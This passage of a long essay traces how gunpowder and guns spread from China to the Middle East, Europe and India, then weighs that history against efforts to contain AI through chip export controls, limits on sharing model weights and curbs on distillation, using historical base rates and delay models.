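All these accounts assume that one society got the technology from another. A few historians argue instead that at least the gun was invented independently. They can reasonably point out that if guns had spread overland from China, they should have turned up in Iran and Russia before France and England. Yet Andrade finds hardly any reliable evidence of guns in Iran or Central Asia before the late fourteenth century, even though the Mongols ruled there.

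Ahmad al-Hassan, a historian of Islamic technology, would solve the puzzle by dating Middle Eastern guns much earlier. He argued that the Mamluks fired hand cannons at the Mongols at Ain Jalut, in Palestine, in 1260. The manuscripts that describe these weapons date from the fourteenth century, but he believed they were copies of older works. Supporters of the early date also cite the North African historian Ibn Khaldun, who described engines that shot small iron balls at the siege of Sijilmasa, in Morocco, in 1274.

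Most specialists reject both claims. Ibn Khaldun was writing about a century after Sijilmasa, when cannon were common, and may have pictured the siege with the weapons of his own day. Needham thought that the engines could have been fire lances. The vocabulary is as ambiguous here as at Maymun-Diz. *Naft* may mean petroleum, and *midfa*, later an Arabic word for cannon, first meant the tube of a naphtha flamethrower and then, Needham concluded, the tube of a fire lance. It would be inconsistent to accept an ambiguous word as proof of gunpowder in Hülegü's army but dismiss it for the Mamluk army that defeated the Mongols four years later. Both cases need other evidence, such as a recipe or a description of the weapon, and for the Mamluks there is none until al-Rammah.

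In *War in World History*, Stephen Morillo, Jeremy Black and Paul Lococo accept that the Chinese invented guns, but describe the early ones as small, unreliable and handheld. They think that Europeans invented guns separately and were ahead in effective cannon, which would explain why guns appeared in England before Iran. Their theory does not depend on the old German legend that a monk named Berthold Schwarz invented gunpowder. Schwarz was probably mythical, and one popular date for his discovery, 1354, is later than the first European cannon.

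Andrade's main argument against a separate European origin is that gunpowder appears in Europe with no record of earlier experiments. Chinese sources record some four centuries of accidents and gradual improvements, whereas in Europe a working mixture turns up in the 1260s and a gun about sixty years later. Needham knew of almost nothing in the west like the large Chinese fire lances. The closest was the "trump", a flame-shooting tube that the defenders of Malta used in 1565, long after Europeans had cannon.

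This argument is very strong for gunpowder itself. Chinese artisans took centuries to learn to purify saltpeter, and it is hard to believe that Europeans did the same without anyone noticing. The argument is weaker for the gun. Someone who already had good powder might have thought of putting it behind a ball in a metal pot, especially with sixty years to try. European chroniclers also paid little attention to gunpowder weapons at first, so a few decades of failed attempts could have left no trace.

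Needham had another reason to think that Europeans copied the gun. Chinese drawings show vase-shaped guns exactly like Walter de Milemete's, and two societies would be unlikely to arrive separately at such an odd design. But the drawings come from manuals that survive in several versions and are hard to date, and Needham conceded that they do not prove which design came first. The surviving guns are better evidence. He counted more than twenty Chinese bronze and iron guns inscribed with dates between 1280 and 1380, and the oldest predate any gun found in Europe.

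The late dates for Iran and Russia may have a simpler explanation than separate invention. Early cannon were too heavy to chase horsemen across open country, and a mounted archer could shoot faster than a man with a handgun. Rulers near the steppe could therefore have known about guns for decades and seen little point in making them. Western Europeans fought over castles, where cannon were much more useful. If so, the dates would reflect who wanted guns rather than the order in which people heard of them. Sellers and travelers could also have gone most of the way by sea, or the records from Iran may not have survived.

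### India

Gunpowder reached India long before European firearms did. In *Gunpowder and firearms* (2004), Khan traces gunpowder to China and dates its arrival in India to the thirteenth century, with the Mongols playing a part. The Portuguese brought European firearms only in the late fifteenth century.

*Introduction of Gun And Gun Powder in India* (2021) summarizes Khan's evidence that several Indian states, including Gujarat and Malwa, began using some kind of firearm between about 1451 and 1476. That was 50 to 75 years before Babur, the founder of the Mughal empire, won the battle of Panipat in 1526, though many people still credit him with introducing guns to India. The Portuguese reached India by sea in 1498, so the earlier weapons must have come from somewhere else. India therefore probably got gunpowder from one direction and, about two centuries later, guns from at least two.

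### What nobody can say

Neither Needham nor Oğuz mentions any ruler along the way who tried to restrict gunpowder in the thirteenth or early fourteenth century. May rejects the argument, open to defenders of the Mongol theory, that the Persian historians never clearly describe gunpowder because the Mongols kept it secret. May's reason is that Juvayni and his successor Rashid al-Din were high officials who wrote freely about military matters. The Mongols did not try to keep their siege specialists in China, since Möngke sent a thousand households of them to Iran. The Song had lost the north more than a century before Hülegü set out and had no control over who traveled west from there.

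No one can say what would have kept gunpowder from reaching Europe. Searching friars for recipes would have been useless if the secret arrived in a merchant's box of firecrackers. Keeping Chinese engineers at home might have stopped al-Rammah from learning about rockets but made no difference to Bacon. And if a European metalworker invented the gun using powder already sold locally, restricting Chinese guns would not have delayed the invention.

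## What the gunpowder case can show about containing AI

Published work on AI policy rarely uses Chinese gunpowder as a precedent, and writers usually choose more recent historical parallels. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that compare AI with the atomic bomb. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) compare US restrictions on AI models with earlier controls on encryption, satellite navigation and Cold War trade.

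### An 880-year ban?

One of the few explicit uses of the gunpowder case comes from an online forum contributor answering a question about how the world could ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. The contributor listed Chinese controls on gunpowder and asked what AI's equivalent of saltpeter, a key ingredient of gunpowder, would be. Their answer was programmable parallel chips, so governments would have to track chipmaking tools, inspect every chip factory and license data centers. The contributor also warned that China's ban had lasted 880 years and left the country helpless in the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, and that a country that banned AGI would be lucky to get 20 years before a rival defeated it.

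China tried to keep gunpowder from foreigners and private dealers but never gave it up, so the case can't show what happens to a country that renounces a weapon. For the first century after the Song dynasty was founded in 960, the court rewarded inventors of gunpowder weapons. Later bans covered trade in the ingredients, but the Song army went on using gunpowder weapons in huge numbers, as did the dynasties that followed. China's weakness in the first Opium War, which began in 1839, needs another explanation. If Andrade is right that constant war sped up the development of gunpowder weapons, long periods of peace may have slowed it down.

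Chinese history also offers an example for people who think containment can work. A reader of Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, responded to a comparison with Britain's attempts to protect its textile technology by pointing out that Chinese dynasties kept silk-making secret for a thousand years. Anyone free to choose among gunpowder, silk and British looms can support almost any conclusion about AI. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", where a reference class is the set of past cases that somebody chooses as comparable.

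### Counting past cases

A larger set of cases should be harder to cherry-pick. For The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past thousand years, counting only official bans by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. He found about 40. Most lasted little longer than a technology of the time normally took to become obsolete, and Kelly concludes that bans are "in effect postponements".

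Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, makes a broader claim with Bhaskar in *The Coming Wave*. The book argues that almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use until it spreads everywhere, and that containing AI therefore looks impossible, although humanity has to find a way. Limiting the claim to "foundational" technologies excludes some possible counterexamples, because if a state had kept an invention to itself until everyone forgot it, nobody would now call it foundational.

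Part of the book's argument is about how people use a technology rather than how widely it spreads. In a passage that Rowe (2025) reprints in *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman argues that the inventors of the atomic bomb had as little power to prevent a nuclear war as Henry Ford had to prevent car crashes. That may be true, but eighty years after the first atomic bomb, only a handful of states have nuclear weapons.

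Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected cases of restraint that contrast with gunpowder's spread. His 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, *Paths Untaken*, lists weapons and machines that governments considered and then delayed or dropped, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. In an online comment, Maas said his full list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis.

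These lists can produce very different base rates, meaning how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Laplace's rule of succession is one simple way to turn a base rate into a forecast. It puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). The rule assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely before considering the evidence, and that the cases are similar enough to share one rate.

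| Cases counted | Successes | Cases | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The Song controls, judged by prevention | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The Song controls, if they caused decades of delay | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The 40 bans in The Technium, all judged failures | 0 | 40 | 1/42, or about 2% |
| The 160 candidates from Maas, all judged successes | 160 | 160 | 161/162, or over 99% |
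| Both lists together | 160 | 200 | 161/202, or about 80% |

The Song case alone moves the estimate from a half to a third if the aim was prevention, or to two thirds if it was delay. The higher figure assumes that the bans caused a long delay, which the 59-year interval before the Jin bombs does not prove. With the longer lists, the estimate depends almost entirely on who compiled the list. Kelly and Maas both include the restrictions on guns in Japan under the shoguns, but Kelly counts them as a ban that eventually ended and gives their length as a century, while Maas counts them as an example of restraint and gives 250 years.

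Neither Kelly's list nor Maas's matches the Song case well. Kelly's bans mostly stopped people from using a technology in their own country, and in most of Maas's cases a government or an inventor decided not to build something. The Song wanted to use gunpowder itself and keep it from its neighbors. The abandoned nuclear programs come closest, because the existing nuclear powers were trying to stop other states from getting the weapons. Neither Kelly nor Maas provides a list of states that tried to keep a technology they were using from a rival that wanted it. A proper base rate for containment would need such a list, with each case judged on prevention, delay and denial.

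Maas accepts that we can usually learn more from recent cases, but finds that none of the usual tests for which societies count as properly technological gives a defensible cutoff. That weakens the case for leaving the Song off such a list on the grounds that a medieval empire has nothing to teach about microchips. Slower change may even make old cases easier to study, because the effects of one invention become visible before the next arrives. This is a fair point in general, but it doesn't help much with the Song bans, where the main difficulty is a shortage of records.

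### Missing cases

Kelly's chart of how long bans lasted seems to show them getting shorter over the centuries, but it would slope downward even if bans were lasting as long as ever, because it includes only bans that had ended. A ban that began in 1600 could appear with a length of up to four centuries, whereas one that began in the 1990s could appear only if it had already ended, and so only if it was short.

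Well-kept secrets are also hard to count, because a device that a state kept secret and never used in public would be missing from every list. The Byzantine Empire guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, so closely that, according to Maas in *Technically Lost*, it was lost and scholars still argue about what was in it. Historians know the weapon existed because the Byzantines used it openly in battle. The Song case is visible partly because containment failed, since the Jin and the Mongols used gunpowder against people who wrote about it.

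Greek fire also shows that strict secrecy can cause a technology to be lost, because the Byzantines' successors could not make it either. The United States had the same problem with Fogbank, a highly classified material in nuclear warheads. By the late 1980s the people responsible had forgotten how to make it, and engineers had to work it out again in the early 2000s.

Failed containment can go unrecorded too, so we can't yet conclude that containment works more often than the records suggest. A border official who took bribes to let saltpeter through had every reason not to write it down, and chroniclers had little reason to record a decree that everyone ignored. Verfassungsblog makes a good case that histories undercount restraint, but nobody has shown that they undercount successful containment more than they undercount leaks.

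### Comparing the carriers

A comparison of how the two technologies travel is more informative than a base rate from one case.

| Carrier | Gunpowder | AI | Easier to contain for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Saltpeter, from many local producers | Advanced chips, from a few factories | Yes |
| Written knowledge | Formulas | Algorithms and research papers | Probably not |
| Skilled people | Artisans | Researchers and engineers | Unclear |
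| Finished products | Captured arrows and bombs | Stolen or published weights | No, except where chips are short |

The forum contributor's comparison of saltpeter to chips holds only up to a point. Both are essential to their technologies, but Song officials had to police an unknown number of people who scraped saltpeter from the ground. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the tiny circuits, cost over $100 million each, and are all made by one Dutch company, ASML. An invader could still capture a chip factory, as the saltpeter districts were captured in 1127, but would probably struggle to keep it running without spare parts and service from foreign suppliers.

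Another difference makes chips harder to control than saltpeter. The Liao could not have rented saltpeter kept in Kaifeng, because firing gunpowder uses it up. A rival today can rent chips on another continent and use them remotely for years without importing them.

Algorithms are closer to the formulas in the 1044 manual because anyone who reads and understands one can use it. They also improve much faster. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with an eighth of the computing power could reach today's level after three halvings, or about two years, if it kept up with the research, although the leaders would have moved on by then.

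The Jin gained gunpowder expertise by capturing artisans at Kaifeng, and countries today can gain AI expertise peacefully by hiring researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski expect experts to move to the countries that offer the best pay and the most computing power. But they also write that "money alone does not buy" the accumulated know-how of the leading laboratories. If much of this know-how is held by whole teams, a country that hires one researcher may gain less of it than the Jin gained from a captured workshop.

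The largest difference between gunpowder weapons and AI models is how easily the finished product can be copied. Each of the 20,000 fire arrows that the Jin took from Kaifeng could burn only once, but a thief who steals a model's weights has as good a copy as the owner and can make more at almost no cost. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3 proliferation*. However, a captured fire arrow needed only a bow, whereas a large model needs a lot of expensive hardware to serve many users. Controls on chips therefore still matter after the weights have leaked, at least for large-scale use.

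Developers can avoid handing over the weights by running a model on their own computers and selling access to it. But competitors can still use the answers they buy to train their own models. Training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to build a model called Alpaca by training LLaMA further on text from an OpenAI model. They soon took it offline over safety concerns, but the instructions remained public. Gunpowder has no close equivalent. A Liao scout could not have learned the recipe by watching Song bombs explode, and even taking apart a captured bomb would not have taught a craftsman how to purify saltpeter.

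### Evidence from current controls

The US controls on chips for China are easier to assess than the Song bans, because people know much more about what would have happened without them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) points out that China's leading chipmaker would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under US pressure. The company would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Instead, the US commerce secretary expected Huawei to produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The year before, China legally imported about a million chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls.

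Smuggling has been extensive. One shell company obtained more than two million chips for Huawei from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Despite the shortage, AI Frontiers found that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, though they may have made it harder to offer those models to many users.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes this to the growing importance of efficient algorithms, and predicts that rivals will get around any single point of control. A test from July 2026 suggests that the gap had not closed. British and American government institutes tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack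 once in ten attempts, while the best American models finished it six or seven times in ten. Prevention had clearly failed, since anyone with enough hardware could soon run a model that sometimes broke into a network by itself. The remaining gap is consistent with delay, but the test doesn't show how much of it the chip controls caused.

Some ways around the controls don't require smuggled chips. AI Frontiers notes that Chinese companies can also try to gain illegal access to American cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet. Chatham House recommends checking who uses advanced AI through the cloud and limiting the kind and number of queries they can run. Such limits might also make distillation harder, since it relies on collecting a stronger model's answers. Chip controls do not stop anyone from collecting those answers, much as the Song trade bans did nothing to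 protect the artisans.

The longest modern test of technology controls is CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) conclude in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that it did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, which got them through smuggling, espionage and third countries. In 1987, for example, American analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, and investigators traced them to milling machines that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold illegally. The evidence that CoCom delayed the Soviets is stronger. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But he was judging his own program, and the CIA reported soon afterwards that the Soviets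 were catching up faster than expected.

Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union lagged mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. It is similarly unclear whether containment explains the Western Xia's apparent lack of gunpowder weapons. China is harder to contain than either, since its companies quickly absorb foreign technology and improve on it.

### What delay is worth

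Supporters of controls can accept most of this and still want them. FDD (2025), a think tank in Washington, argues that well-targeted controls delay and degrade China's ability to train and run advanced AI, and can be worthwhile without being perfect. The time gained would let the United States expand allied production, tighten enforcement and put its own AI to use. To rebut this argument, critics have to show more than that the controls leak. They have to show that the delay is too short to matter or that the controls do more harm than the delay justifies.

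Lewis, in *H200*, argues that the controls are not worth their drawbacks, because they make a rival's programs more expensive and less capable, but not by enough to give the United States an advantage. Asia Society's *Rethinking the small yard high fence* adds that the restrictions sped up Chinese investment in domestic alternatives. FDD replies that China had been funding its own chip industry since 2014, before the current controls. Both claims can be true, since controls can speed up a program that began before them. Controls can also alienate allies. In June 2026 the United States required licenses before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models off for everyone. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable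 overnight.

How long a control delays a rival depends on the rival's other routes to the technology. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) gives each route a yearly rate, adds the rates together and divides one by the total to get the expected wait. Suppose a rival would need four years on average to steal an equivalent model, four to get one from a foreign release and two to distill one. The rates are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so the expected wait is one year. Stopping theft alone extends it to only sixteen months, while stopping distillation alone extends it to two years. Similarly, the capture of Kaifeng's artisans gave the Jin such a fast route that closing the saltpeter trade made almost no difference to them. The same ban could have mattered much more to the Liao, who had no captured workshop.

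In Commey's model, a control can also delay the wrong people. Using rates that Commey assumed rather than measured, sophisticated attackers who can't get an AI model directly have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, compared with 50% for ordinary defenders, so withholding the AI model holds back the defenders more. But amateur criminals may have no other route, so releasing the weights would help them most, and nobody can recall a copy afterwards. Commey therefore does not conclude that release is always better.

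Delay is also worth little to a government or company that has no plan for using it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarizes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would leak even from a project as secret as Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb. Ord thinks rival teams would stay close behind, leaving very little time for research on how to keep a powerful AI safe. He advises doing that research early and not counting on a lead at the end.
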